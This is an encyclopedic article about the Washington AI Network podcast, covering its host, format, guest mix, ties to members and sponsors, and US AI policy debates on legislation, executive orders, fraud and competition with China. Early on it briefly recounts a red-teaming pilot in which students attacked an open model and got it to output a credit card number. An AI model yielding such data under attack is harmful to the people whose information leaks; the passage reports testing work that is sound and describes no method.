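# The Washington AI Network podcast: format, guests and recurring AI policy themes

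## How the podcast is made and who appears on it

The Washington AI Network podcast is an interview programme about artificial intelligence policy in the United States. Tammy Haddad, a former television executive, has hosted it since 2023, and her company, Haddad Media, produces it. The Washington AI Network, a membership and events forum that Haddad founded the same year, publishes the podcast. Most guests make AI policy, work for companies it affects, or study and write about it. The podcast had reached episode 80 by 20 August 2026.

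Before the podcast, Haddad worked in political television. The Washington AI Network's "about" page lists her past jobs as vice president and political director of the cable channel MSNBC and executive producer of *Hardball with Chris Matthews* and *Larry King Live*. Both were interview shows that relied on well-known guests and the week's news, as the podcast largely does.

### The first episode

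Haddad recorded the first episode on 20 July 2023, at the Washington AI Network's first gathering. According to the network's announcement, the audience was 50 invited guests, including White House and congressional staff, diplomats, business leaders and journalists. The hosting platform Audioboom lists the release date as 4 August.

The two guests were Victoria Espinel and Kellee Wicker. Espinel ran BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association, and sat on the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advised President Biden. Wicker directed the science and technology programme at the Wilson Center, a think tank that was teaching members of Congress about AI. Haddad told the audience that her company set up the forum because "there's nothing more important than AI now", according to the transcript of Washington AI Network's *AI Summer Download* (2023).

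Much of the conversation was introductory. Haddad said she had never heard of red teaming, so Wicker explained that a developer hires people to attack a product before its release, then fixes the problems they find. Wicker then described a pilot held the day before at Howard University, where about 25 students made about 1,000 attacks on an open model in an hour. The winning attack got the model to produce a credit card number, which may have been invented. Wicker argued that testers who resemble a system's builders will miss what the builders missed, and she saw the pilot as early support for this. A much larger public exercise, with 3,500 participants and models from eight companies, was planned for the DEF CON security conference the next month.

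The two guests differed slightly when Haddad asked about government licences for AI systems, an idea OpenAI had raised that day. Espinel doubted that licensing was the most efficient form of regulation. Wicker saw a case for it at the top of the market. The usual objection is that licences keep small firms out, but she thought the cost of computing power and data already kept them out of that tier, and that government knows how to run a licensing system. Haddad moved on without asking either guest to answer the other.

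Haddad also had Miriam Vogel, who ran the nonprofit EqualAI and chaired the advisory committee, stand up in the audience and describe her work. Vogel was the guest on episode 2 a month later and returned for episodes 11 and 64.

### Format

Haddad usually interviews one guest, or a panel of two to five. According to the directory Play Podcasts, the first 75 episodes total about 45 hours and have a median length of 34 minutes. Most run between 27 and 42 minutes. The shortest lasts ten minutes and consists of highlights from a keynote by Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA, plus an exchange with Haddad. The two longest, at 64 minutes each, are panels at university venues. The first 80 episodes came out at an average of almost exactly one a fortnight, though the pace varied, with nine in 2023, 32 in 2024 and 25 in 2025.

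Haddad records many episodes live before an audience. The House at 1229, a Washington venue, appears repeatedly in the listings, and she has also recorded at FBI headquarters, the Élysée Palace in Paris and the Irish ambassador's residence. She also records groups of episodes at trade shows and conferences, including two at the South by Southwest festival in Texas in March 2025 and four across two NVIDIA conferences that year. Episodes from these events tend to combine short interviews with several exhibitors rather than feature one official for half an hour.

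Some episodes are tied to an event or a named series. Two came from the TGAIFriday Lunch, which the network holds during the weekend of the White House Correspondents' dinner. In August 2025 Haddad opened a series called the CTO Sessions with Alex Miller, the US Army's chief technology officer. No later episode has that label in the Play Podcasts list, although the chief technology officer of the Department of Veterans Affairs appeared that November.

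Other journalists occasionally host in Haddad's place. CNN anchor Pamela Brown led the panel in episode 28. Sumi Somaskanda of BBC News hosted episode 71, with the chief executive of the travel company Booking Holdings. She returned in August 2026 to interview the chief executive of Siemens (Washington AI Network, *Siemens AG CEO Roland Busch is Racing to Build AI's Physical Foundation*, 2026).

That article is one of the network's write-ups, which accompany the audio and both report and advertise an episode. Another, Washington AI Network's *"Dark Side of the Boom" Author and Savi Security CEO and Co-Founder* (2026), opens with a Washington dateline, like a press release. The write-ups are useful for learning what a guest proposed, but readers need a transcript or the recording to judge how hard Haddad pressed.

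### Episode 68: the US Tech Force

Episode 68, released on 16 January 2026, was a large live recording about the US Tech Force, a federal programme to bring technologists into government service. The network made the episode with Johns Hopkins University and recorded it in the theatre of the university's Bloomberg Center in Washington.

Haddad began with Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the agency that oversees federal hiring. Three others joined the conversation: Arun Gupta, chief executive of the NobleReach Foundation; Justin Fanelli, the Navy's chief technology officer; and Christopher Watkins of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. According to the Washington AI Network listing on Play Podcasts, they discussed hiring by skill, early-career recruitment, movement between public and private jobs, and the use of AI in decisions at security and civilian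 agencies.

The panelists knew the subject well, but none of them was very independent of the programme. Kupor came to discuss its launch, Gupta's foundation was a founding partner, and Watkins worked for a laboratory of the university that co-produced the event. The listing includes no union representative, outside specialist in federal hiring or member of Congress. The four speakers could use the hour to explain how the government wanted the Tech Force to work, but they were less likely to question whether the plan would succeed.

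The episode won the podcast a 2026 Communicator Award of Excellence in Science and Technology, the top grade in a competition run by the Academy of Interactive and Visual Arts. The Washington AI Network's podcast page also lists a 2025 Award of Excellence and a lesser Award of Distinction for episode 32, on AI in health care. That episode's guests were Ted Leonsis, an investor in the health company Zephyr AI, and Grant Verstandig, its co-founder. According to the same page, the judges come from organisations including Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the Smithsonian Institution.

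### Who the guests are

The table below groups guests by role, before and after Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. The split falls between episode 42, released on 12 January, and episode 43, released on 31 January.

The count covers 75 episodes: 1 to 22, 26 to 76, the Siemens interview and episode 80. It includes each person named in a listing as an interviewee or panellist, once per episode, under the job they held at the time. It excludes guest hosts, people who gave only opening remarks and people who were heard only from a conference stage. Investors and trade associations count as industry. "Others" covers former officials, Georgia's secretary of state and two YouTube hosts.

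| Role | Before 20 January 2025 (39 episodes) | After 20 January 2025 (36 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of Congress | 4 (7%) | 2 (3%) |
| Federal officials and military officers | 13 (23%) | 6 (8%) |
| Industry | 15 (27%) | 46 (61%) |
| Advocates, researchers and academics | 13 (23%) | 9 (12%) |
| Journalists | 6 (11%) | 2 (3%) |
| Foreign officials | 2 (4%) | 5 (7%) |
| Others | 3 (5%) | 5 (7%) |
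| Total appearances | 56 | 75 |

Industry's share of appearances more than doubled. Part of the rise comes from the conference episodes, four of which account for 17 of the 46 industry appearances in the second period. Industry guests still make up half of the appearances in that period's other episodes. The number of episodes with at least one industry guest also rose, from 9 of 39 in the first period to 24 of 36 in the second, while the number with a serving federal official fell from 11 to 5.

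The listings fit two possible explanations for this. Biden administration officials may have been keener to appear because they had new AI bodies and an executive order to explain. Or the reason may be that the network had grown and was dealing with more companies.

The 131 appearances came from 118 people, four of whom appeared three times each: Vogel, Gupta, the Axios reporter Ina Fried, and Teresa Carlson of the investment firm General Catalyst. Eleven episodes feature the author of a recent book. Surprisingly for a programme about AI policy, nobody employed by OpenAI or Anthropic gave an interview in the episodes counted, although episode 44 includes remarks that OpenAI's Sam Altman made on stage at the Paris AI summit in February 2025.

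The list of recent episodes has gaps. Episode 76, from June 2026, is Washington AI Network's *Silverado Policy Accelerator's Maureen Hinman*, an interview with the chair of a policy organisation about minerals and energy. Episode 80 is Washington AI Network's *"Dark Side of the Boom" Author Patrick Coughlin on AI Scams*. The Siemens interview, which the network announced in a post of 7 August, must be number 77, 78 or 79. The network's website has two items between the Hinman and Siemens interviews, one on cybersecurity and one on a panel at the Aspen Ideas Festival. These could be the other two episodes, but neither headline mentions a podcast.

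Two later items on the Washington AI Network's website may be podcast episodes. One reports a warning from Kevin Roose, a former technology columnist for *The New York Times* who now contributes to *The Atlantic*, that AI is moving faster than government. The other is about a book by Ron Johnson, the creator of the Apple Store. Neither headline has an episode number or the word "podcast", but the site's headline for the Coughlin interview also lacks both, so this is weak evidence that the items aren't episodes. The table leaves both men out, and including them would barely change it.

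### Members, partners and independence

The podcast's Apple Podcasts entry calls the Washington AI Network a "dynamic bipartisan forum" with guests from industry, government and civil society. Members of Congress from both parties have appeared. Before January 2025, the podcast interviewed three Democrats (Chuck Schumer, Brian Schatz and Kevin Mullin) and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. Another Republican, French Hill, gave opening remarks at episode 28. The only two members interviewed in the later episodes counted, Mike Rounds and Zach Nunn, are Republicans. The balance has therefore shifted with power in Washington, as one would expect of a show meant to feature whoever is making policy.

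Haddad Media, which produces the podcast, is also a consultancy, so it could have financial ties to guests of either party. According to the network's "about" page, it devises strategies for media brands, technology companies, start-ups and nonprofits, but the page doesn't list any of them. A White House Correspondents Insider profile from around the 2016 election campaign lists Google, Bloomberg and HBO as clients. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, was the guest on episode 50 in April 2025, but the profile is too old to show whether Google was still a client then.

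The links through the network are better documented. The Consumer Technology Association, the trade body that runs the CES electronics show, is a member of the network. One of its executives appeared in episode 47, and its two leaders previewed CES in episode 65. Haddad then recorded two episodes at the show. The Siemens interview took place at the association's Washington premises, where the association's chief executive gave a welcome. The podcast has similar links with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington organisation concerned with technology competition with China. Its chief executive previewed its AI Expo in episode 54, and Haddad recorded episode 55 at the expo.

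Booking Holdings hosted a reception with the network some months before its chief executive appeared in episode 71. General Catalyst's policy institute convened a national security event with the network, and the institute's president, Carlson, appeared in episode 56, which was also about national security. Advocacy groups have had similar access. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-hosted a Washington AI Network book event two months before episode 28. Sanjay Poonen, chief executive of the data security company Cohesity, appeared in episodes 62 and 72, but the listings don't identify Cohesity as a member or sponsor.

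NVIDIA staff appear in seven of the first 75 episodes (35, 52, 53, 58, 60, 61 and 75), more than any other company's, and all but one of these came after January 2025. Four of the seven were recorded at NVIDIA's own conferences, where the company chose the speakers and the products on show. NVIDIA matters enough to AI policy to justify frequent invitations, but an interview at the company's own product launch is a weak setting for hard questions about topics such as its chip sales abroad.

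The show has still featured critics of large companies. In episode 42, Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, warned about surveillance by technology firms. Coughlin attacked Meta's income from fraudulent advertisers three months after Meta's president and chief technology officer had been guests. However, no episode listing describes a conversation between an executive and a critic of that executive's firm.

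The podcast credits Haddad Media, and the network publicises its members and event partners on its site, but the episode descriptions do not repeat those ties. The description of episode 65 introduces the leaders of the Consumer Technology Association without mentioning membership, and the one for episode 71 does not mention the earlier reception. Some press coverage also comes from a related outlet. An article calling the first CTO Session an "exclusive interview" appeared in White House Correspondents Insider, a joint venture of Haddad Media and the events publisher BizBash. Neither that article nor the network's own pages contain outside criticism of these arrangements, though such sources would be unlikely to include it.

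## Federal legislation and executive action

Several guests have argued that Congress should write the main rules on AI. By December 2026, Congress had passed some narrow AI laws but no general one, and presidents of both parties had acted through executive orders instead.

### The Senate's closed-door forum in 2023

Two episodes in September 2023 covered the first AI Insight Forum, a private meeting at which Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, brought together technology executives, senators, unions and civil rights groups. Cat Zakrzewski, a technology policy reporter at *The Washington Post*, previewed it in episode 3 and described a choice between creating an AI agency and relying on existing ones. She told Haddad that OpenAI and Microsoft had endorsed a new agency, but that some advocates feared industry lobbyists would capture it (Washington AI Network, 2023). Existing agencies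 had already begun to act, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection law.

Zakrzewski thought competition with China could unite the parties, but she also expected it to weigh against strict rules, because opponents could argue that regulation would slow American companies. She called it an open question whether a divided Congress could pass anything significant with an election approaching. Her reporting gave a reason not to rely on company policies in the meantime. OpenAI had banned the riskiest political uses of ChatGPT, but the chatbot still produced messages aimed at narrow groups of voters, whichever candidate she named.

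Maya Wiley, who leads the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, attended the forum and described it in episode 4. She was one of 24 guests, only four of whom were advocates, according to Washington AI Network's *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference* (2023). She said senators differed widely over which parts of AI to legislate on, which is compatible with Schumer's later recollection of unanimous agreement that government should be involved.

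### Obernolte and Mullin on deepfakes and copyright

On 30 January 2024, Haddad interviewed two California members of the House at a network reception called "The Path Forward: AI Legislation". Jay Obernolte, a Republican with a background in programming, was vice chair of the Congressional AI Caucus, and Kevin Mullin, a Democrat, sat on the House science committee.

Both wanted Congress to create a regulatory framework. Mullin worried about AI-assisted manipulation of elections. He counted 88 elections around the world that year, some of them in democracies without rules to prevent such manipulation. He wanted a framework that could adapt to future uses of the technology.

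Obernolte called copyright one of the "major pillars" of the job, according to Washington AI Network's *House AI Caucus Vice Chair Rep. Jay Obernolte and Rep. Kevin Mullin* (2024). He thought the hard question was how much a model must alter a work before the result is no longer derivative. He considered lawsuits by creators justified and mentioned the one *The New York Times* had brought. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't propose where to draw the line.

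He was more specific about deepfakes. He opposed watermarks on AI-generated content because only honest people would add them, and preferred to mark authentic content instead. Zakrzewski had said that simple steps such as flipping an image could defeat some watermarks. A mark of authenticity avoids this problem because a forger gains nothing by removing it, but it helps only if most cameras and publishers adopt it.

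Obernolte later co-chaired a bipartisan House task force on AI. That November, he stressed how hard it would be to write a deepfake law. Everyone could agree that faking a politician's words was bad, he argued in WTOP's *Road to Responsible AI* (2024), but "how do you articulate that in legislation?" The task force released its report in December, and Obernolte described it as a roadmap for Congress in the Office of Leader Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024).

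Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, but does not address the election deepfakes that concerned Mullin. In May 2026 Ted Lieu, the task force's Democratic co-chair, proposed a broader bill on deepfakes and protection for AI whistleblowers. He told CNBC that the bill was "not designed to be controversial" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *AI bill would crack down on deepfake distribution and protect whistleblowers*, 2026).

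### Schumer's plan for the Senate

Schumer appeared on 8 May 2024, on stage at the Special Competitive Studies Project's AI Expo. He led the Senate AI Working Group with fellow Democrat Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. By then the group had held nine forums, on subjects including the workforce, elections, privacy and liability, according to the roadmap it later published.

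Schumer told Haddad that the next steps were to release that roadmap within weeks and have each committee turn its part into bills. He did not want to wait for one comprehensive law, because some subjects were ready before others. Amy Klobuchar's Rules Committee was almost ready with election bills, and the Commerce and Homeland Security committees were well advanced. Health, housing and education lagged behind. His model was the CHIPS and Science Act, which grew out of a conversation with Young on exercise bikes in the Senate gym.

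Schumer distinguished "transformational" innovation, such as curing cancer, from "sustainable" innovation, meaning safeguards. The second term let him present regulation as part of progress. He also argued in Washington AI Network's *Majority Leader Chuck Schumer Interview with Tammy Haddad* (2024) that without safeguards, companies that cut corners could gain an advantage over careful ones, and a public backlash over jobs or safety could halt AI development.

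On jobs, he wanted to avoid the mistakes of globalization, which had made the world richer while politicians ignored the workers who lost out. He retold a Las Vegas union leader's story about a hotel chain that used AI to schedule its cleaners. The system had one cleaner finish a room at 9:20 and start another at 9:30 in a tower half a mile away. The chain fixed the problem only after its workers had a say.

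When Haddad asked for a hint of the roadmap's contents, Schumer answered with a joke. She then reminded him that he had promised results in "months, not years". He said he hoped some bills would pass by the end of the year, though "not everything, maybe not most".

The roadmap came out the following week. The group called for emergency spending on AI research and testing standards, new transparency requirements and studies of AI's effect on jobs, DRG News reported on 16 May. Schumer then pressed committee chairs to produce bills, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*. Two months after the roadmap, he announced that the Commerce and Homeland Security committees were amending and voting on the bills, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Commending Efforts*.

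Most of the plan stalled there. Bills on technical standards, a shared national research resource and AI education passed the Senate Commerce Committee, but one of their sponsors complained at a later committee hearing that they "got held up". Bills that have not become law lapse when a Congress ends, and Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025. Using separate bills had let the faster committees start early, but each bill still needed Senate floor time and a House majority.

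### What officials could do without Congress

Ben Buchanan, President Biden's special adviser on AI, explained in June 2024 how far the White House could act alone. Fifteen companies had voluntarily committed to measures that included independent attack-testing of their models before release and public reports on them. Haddad objected that people don't even read their privacy settings. Buchanan replied that the reports had attracted far more attention, and that anyone could use them to hold a company to its commitments.

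Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Elizabeth Kelly helped to write before she led the US AI Safety Institute, went further. It used the Defense Production Act, which Buchanan called a "wartime authority", to require developers of the most advanced models to give the government detailed safety test results before release. But he acknowledged in the transcript from Washington AI Network (2024) that the government still could not force companies to disclose their training data publicly or to label AI-generated images. He told Haddad that "at some point we are going to need Congress."

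Obernolte had already argued in episode 11 that the Constitution gave the president no authority to impose the order's reporting duty. He thought the duty might be a good idea, but that the government would probably lose in court. No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

Rohit Chopra, director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), placed more emphasis on laws already in force. Ten days before Trump returned to office, he warned Haddad that companies could link people's payment records to other personal data and charge each customer a different price, as an airline might if it learned that someone had to reach a funeral quickly. Chopra wanted agencies to "aggressively" use existing laws against intrusive surveillance. He also wanted limits on the personal data companies collect, some of which goes into AI models.

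Chopra also said he intended to finish his five-year term, according to Washington AI Network's *CFPB Director Rohit Chopra Discusses AI Oversight* (2025), and asked whether "deleting agencies" would invite a financial crisis or mass fraud. A month later, Axios (2025) reported that the Trump administration had fired him, closed the bureau's headquarters and ordered it to stop work, which halted its efforts on AI. By April he was urging California and other states to fill the gap, according to Miller's *Fired US CFPB director continues to push for privacy regulation, AI standards* (2025). Chopra hadn't needed to wait for Congress because he used existing law, but this also meant the next president could reverse his policy.

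### Rounds and Nunn at South by Southwest

In March 2025 Haddad interviewed two Republicans at the South by Southwest festival. Senator Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a member of Schumer's former working group, co-chaired the Senate AI Caucus. Representative Zach Nunn of Iowa promoted two bills, the AI PLAN Act and the CLARITY Act.

The description of the podcast, Washington AI Network's *AI Revolution*, presents Nunn's AI PLAN Act and CLARITY Act as measures to streamline regulation and build an American blockchain (a shared digital ledger that is hard to alter) infrastructure. That gives little idea of the AI PLAN Act, which would require three federal departments to prepare a strategy against the use of AI in fraud and other financial crimes but would not set rules for AI developers. Nunn's CLARITY Act is easy to confuse with the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act, a cryptocurrency bill that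 French Hill introduced two months later and the House passed in July 2025. Neither of Nunn's bills appears to have become law by December 2026.

In Washington AI Network's *Sen. Mike Rounds Predicts AI Could Cure Cancer in Five Years* (2025), Rounds said, "Over the next five years, we can cure the vast majority of cancers". His reason was that AI could process more research in milliseconds than a single laboratory could in 200 years. The podcast's description has a softer version of his claim, in which AI "could help cure" most cancers.

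Rounds had a personal interest in the subject because his wife Jean had died of cancer. At an earlier Senate panel he had predicted "incredible advances" over the next five years, according to Hub City Radio's *Senator Rounds talks about use of AI in cancer and disease research*. By 2025 he was predicting cures within another five years.

The new deadline is March 2030, so it is too early to call the prediction wrong. But reading research faster doesn't remove the need to test treatments on patients, which takes years. Data can be another obstacle. Rounds and Heinrich later proposed the Homestake AI Act to give researchers a secure collection of genetic data from extreme environments. In *Rounds Introduces Legislation to Expedite Scientific Research on Diseases*, published by Senator Rounds' office, Pat Gelsinger, an investor who supports the bill, warned that technological progress alone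 "won't cure cancer".

### Cairncross on cybercrime

Haddad interviewed National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in March 2026, when the Trump administration had a new cyber strategy and an executive order on cybercrime. She recorded the conversation live at The House at 1229 with a second guest, Sanjay Poonen of the data security company Cohesity.

Cairncross attributed the problem to incentives. He argued that attacks offer "a huge payoff for very little cost", while defenders have more and more weak points to protect. AI makes attacks faster and more rewarding. He therefore wanted the United States and its allies to impose real consequences on attackers. Earlier that month he had argued that the country could no longer rely mainly on resilience and response, according to Threat Beat's *Deterrence and the new National Cyber Strategy* (2026).

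Poonen agreed on the division of labour, arguing that companies could handle defence, "but we need the government to play cyber offense". He also urged the government to modernise its systems with secure infrastructure, which could benefit companies like his. The Washington AI Network's account, *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Cohesity CEO Sanjay Poonen* (2026), contains no measure of whether attackers' costs had risen.

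Trump then issued another order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", numbered 14409 according to Center for Internet Security's *Episode 193*. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), it has three operative parts: upgrades to federal systems, a voluntary 30-day review of the most advanced AI models, and priority for prosecuting AI-enabled cyber threats. The prosecutions fit Cairncross's aim of increasing the consequences for attackers. Because the review is voluntary, it avoids Obernolte's objection to Biden's compulsory reporting, but developers can decline it.

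### Coughlin on fraud

Patrick Coughlin, co-founder of the consumer security company Savi Security, appeared in August 2026 to discuss his book on AI scams. He began his research after criminals used a clone of his sister's voice to tell his mother that they had kidnapped her daughter. They demanded $1,200. His mother ended the call and checked that her daughter was safe before sending any money.

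Coughlin estimated that Americans had lost $200 billion to digital fraud in 12 months and that losses were growing by 25–30% a year. He cited data from the FTC and the FBI, but the FBI's internet crime centre recorded only $16.6 billion in reported losses for 2024. Many victims never report a fraud, so the true total is certainly higher, but an estimate of $200 billion must rest largely on assumptions about unreported losses. The estimate also covers all digital fraud, not just scams that use AI. Coughlin sells an app that identifies scams, which gives him an interest in making the problem look large.

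Coughlin's most distinctive proposal was a know-your-customer rule for AI. Anyone buying bulk access to a model through an API, the interface that lets other software use it, would have to prove their identity. He compared this with existing controls on bulk purchases of fertilizer and pharmacy products. The rule would not affect most ordinary users, and it would help investigators identify bulk buyers. However, it would not stop criminals from downloading and running an open model, and some could buy access through front companies.

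He also wanted the government to enforce fraud and money-laundering laws against platforms that knowingly profit from scams. As an example, he cited Reuters reporting that Meta earned about 10% of its advertising revenue from fraudulent advertisers. But Washington AI Network also quoted him as arguing that if current mandates covered this conduct, "then you'd see enforcement actions". This suggests that Congress would also need to create new duties.

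Coughlin rejected the claim that regulation would put the United States at a disadvantage against China, pointing out that China already regulates AI far more extensively and requires watermarks. This is a good argument against the idea that a country must avoid regulation to compete, though it doesn't show how much any particular rule would hurt American competitiveness. He added that if the models were even half as dangerous as their makers warned, the government should control who gets access to them.

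The know-your-customer proposal was less than four months old in early December 2026. Trump's June order had already made AI-enabled crime a priority for prosecutors, but Coughlin wanted sellers to screen buyers before an attack happened.

### Who should make the rules

Schumer, Obernolte, Mullin and Buchanan thought the broadest rules had to come from Congress. Buchanan saw presidential power as a way to make progress in the meantime, and Cairncross was carrying out the president's strategy. Chopra relied on agencies and existing law, as Coughlin partly did. In the network's accounts of these episodes, no guest wanted the states to lead, and Chopra turned to them only after losing his job.

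Coughlin counted roughly 1,200 state AI bills and wanted federal leadership instead, because scammers can exploit differences between states. Many bills never become law, so that number overstates how many rules companies face. If Congress preempted state laws without replacing them, scammers would have more room.

Obernolte has long wanted Washington to take charge of AI policy. POLITICO's 2024 podcast interview with him was titled *Obernolte: Sorry, California. DC will set the AI agenda*. But attempts to preempt state AI laws have met strong resistance. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A federal policy framework followed by April 2026, which was not binding but was likely to shape legislation, according to Consumer Finance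 Monitor (2026).

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft would also extend through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, which is relevant to the public-private cooperation Poonen wanted. In return for the freeze on state laws, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year, Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. Limiting the override to laws on AI development might leave states free to regulate how people use AI, including for fraud, but much would depend on how courts distinguish development from use.

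Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since December 2025. It maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Obernolte made a similar complaint about Biden's order. Both accused the executive branch of claiming a power that belonged to Congress. That objection would not apply to a preemption law passed by Congress.

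The November 2026 midterm elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) argues that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws. Reviving Obernolte's draft would require support from House Democrats, who rejected the first version.

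## National security and competition with China

Many guests have described AI as a race between the United States and China. Some meant a race to equip the armed forces, while others meant one to sell chips, build power stations or automate factories. Guests can therefore invoke the race to support very different policies. The Wire China reported that Chris Wright, the energy secretary, cited the need to outrun China when defending tax credits for nuclear and geothermal power. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, used the race to argue against copyright holders suing AI companies.

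### Bajraktari and the 2025 deadline

Ylli Bajraktari has made the podcast's broadest case for treating AI as a contest between states. He was executive director of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, and now leads the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In March 2024 he told Haddad that his old Pentagon boss, Bob Work, had wanted "competition" in SCSP's name because "in competition you either win or lose", according to the Washington AI Network (2024) transcript.

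Bajraktari compared AI to electricity. He argued that the economy, schools and the military would all come to depend on it, so a country that fell behind in AI would fall behind in everything else. The comparison is a good reason to think AI matters, but it gives less support to the idea of a single winner, because countries that electrified late still benefited.

Bajraktari's example of 5G mobile networks was more persuasive. He argued that China had subsidised the equipment maker Huawei, and that much of the world now relied on Chinese-built networks. A country can't easily replace such a network, so the first supplier keeps its advantage for years. He wanted to make sure the United States never "got 5G'd" again, in AI or any other technology.

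He also wanted the government to ban TikTok or force its Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it, arguing that the app came from a hostile competitor and that China didn't allow American platforms to operate freely there. When Haddad asked whether a sale could separate the two companies, he thought it was technically possible but doubted that China would give up the algorithm. He expected court cases to delay any outcome beyond the November election.

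Bajraktari was right about the delay. President Biden signed a law requiring a sale or ban of TikTok in April 2024, the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement. A joint venture with mostly non-Chinese owners took over TikTok's American service in January 2026. The deal went further than Bajraktari had expected, but it fell short of the complete separation he wanted because ByteDance kept a minority stake.

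The interview's most testable goal was for the military to be "AI combat-ready by 2025", as Washington AI Network's *SCSP CEO Ylli Bajraktari Calls on U.S. to be AI Combat-Ready* (2024) put it. Bajraktari told Haddad this meant that AI would work in the background, as electricity does, and that the Pentagon would no longer struggle to buy software, recruit people or change its procurement systems. The goal was part of SCSP's Offset-X plan, which also called for large numbers of small, networked drones and for soldiers to work closely with AI.

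By that definition, the Pentagon almost certainly missed the deadline. In August 2025 the Army's technology chief was still trying to fix procurement. In January 2026 his Navy counterpart, Justin Fanelli, joined the podcast's panel on the US Tech Force, a programme that exists because agencies still need technologists. Fanelli has also described government as in "very early days" with AI, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Human-Centered Leadership is Key to Government's AI Evolution*. The Pentagon gave its staff wide access to commercial chatbots in December 2025, but Bajraktari had asked for much more.

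Bajraktari returned to the podcast in May 2025. The description of that episode, Washington AI Network's *Strategic Intelligence* (2025), lists military drones, recruitment, China's ambitions and Trump's trip to the Middle East. It does not mention TikTok or the readiness deadline, which was then seven months away. On the day the episode came out, Bajraktari presented an SCSP report on China's data centres to journalists at the Defense Writers Group (2025).

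His emphasis seems to have shifted from keeping Chinese products out to spreading American ones. That July he praised Trump's AI Action Plan as part of "winning the techno-economic competition of the 21st century", according to SCSP (2025). One of the plan's aims was for allies to adopt American models, hardware and standards. This would apply the lesson of 5G, with the United States rather than China as the early supplier.

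SCSP is a nonprofit, but it has ties to companies that could profit from military spending. Schmidt has started a drone company, and SCSP's annual AI Expo brings technology companies together with agencies that might buy from them. The first expo had more than 11,000 registrations, and companies including Palantir and NVIDIA attended, according to The Washington Times (2024). Both of Bajraktari's interviews promoted a forthcoming expo, and in the first he invited Haddad to record there.

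Rob Silvers, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security and another guest in 2024, thought the United States was ahead in AI but told Haddad it was "not a foregone conclusion" that it would stay there (Washington AI Network, 2024). He also described blocking imports made with forced Uyghur labour, a part of the rivalry with China that better AI models would do little to settle.

Christopher Kirchhoff, who helped found the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit to bring in Silicon Valley technology, called the state of national defence an emergency. He urged officials to experiment with new weapons, according to Washington AI Network's *Christopher Kirchhoff, co-founder of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU)* (2024). His views were close to Bajraktari's but don't support them entirely independently. Kirchhoff had worked as an assistant to Schmidt, according to Conversations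 with Tyler's *Christopher Kirchhoff on Military Innovation and the Future of War* (2024).

### What the Navy and Army wanted to buy

The military's technology chiefs saw the race largely as a matter of how quickly they could put existing technology to use. Fanelli told Haddad in April 2025 that the Pentagon was shedding "technical debt", the accumulated cost of keeping outdated systems running. He said it was moving at "flank speed", a ship's maximum, to outpace China, according to Washington AI Network's *Navy CTO Justin Fanelli and Space Llama Engineer Zane Price*. His argument depends on old systems being a major reason for the military's slowness. That is plausible, since they take up money and staff, but retiring them won't help much if their replacements take years to buy.

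The other guest was Zane Price, an engineer at the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton. He was there to explain Space Llama, a version of Meta's open model Llama 3.2 for the International Space Station. It lets astronauts search technical documents and instructions without an internet connection. It was meant to replace paper manuals and make the crew less reliant on instructions from the ground, according to Via Satellite's *Booz Allen and Meta Tailor Llama AI Model for the ISS* (2025).

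The project might interest the Navy because a warship can also lose its connection. The Navy can run an open model on its own computers and modify it without asking the developer, which can help it adopt AI faster. But China and other rivals can download the same model. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's military had adapted an earlier version of Llama.

The publicity for Space Llama was also stronger than the evidence. The podcast's description called it the first system of its kind to give astronauts direct access to information, but Booz Allen had already put a generative model on the station in summer 2024. Reim's *Booz Allen, Meta Test 'Space Llama' AI System On Space Station* reports that a test on 24 April 2025 found the system "fully functional", but that doesn't mean it was useful. In *Booz Allen Hamilton, Meta Send an LLM to the Stars*, Booz Allen's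 technology chief called it a "proof of concept". The company also guaranteed that the model would never hallucinate, or invent false information. Restricting a language model to approved documents can reduce such errors, but it can't rule them out.

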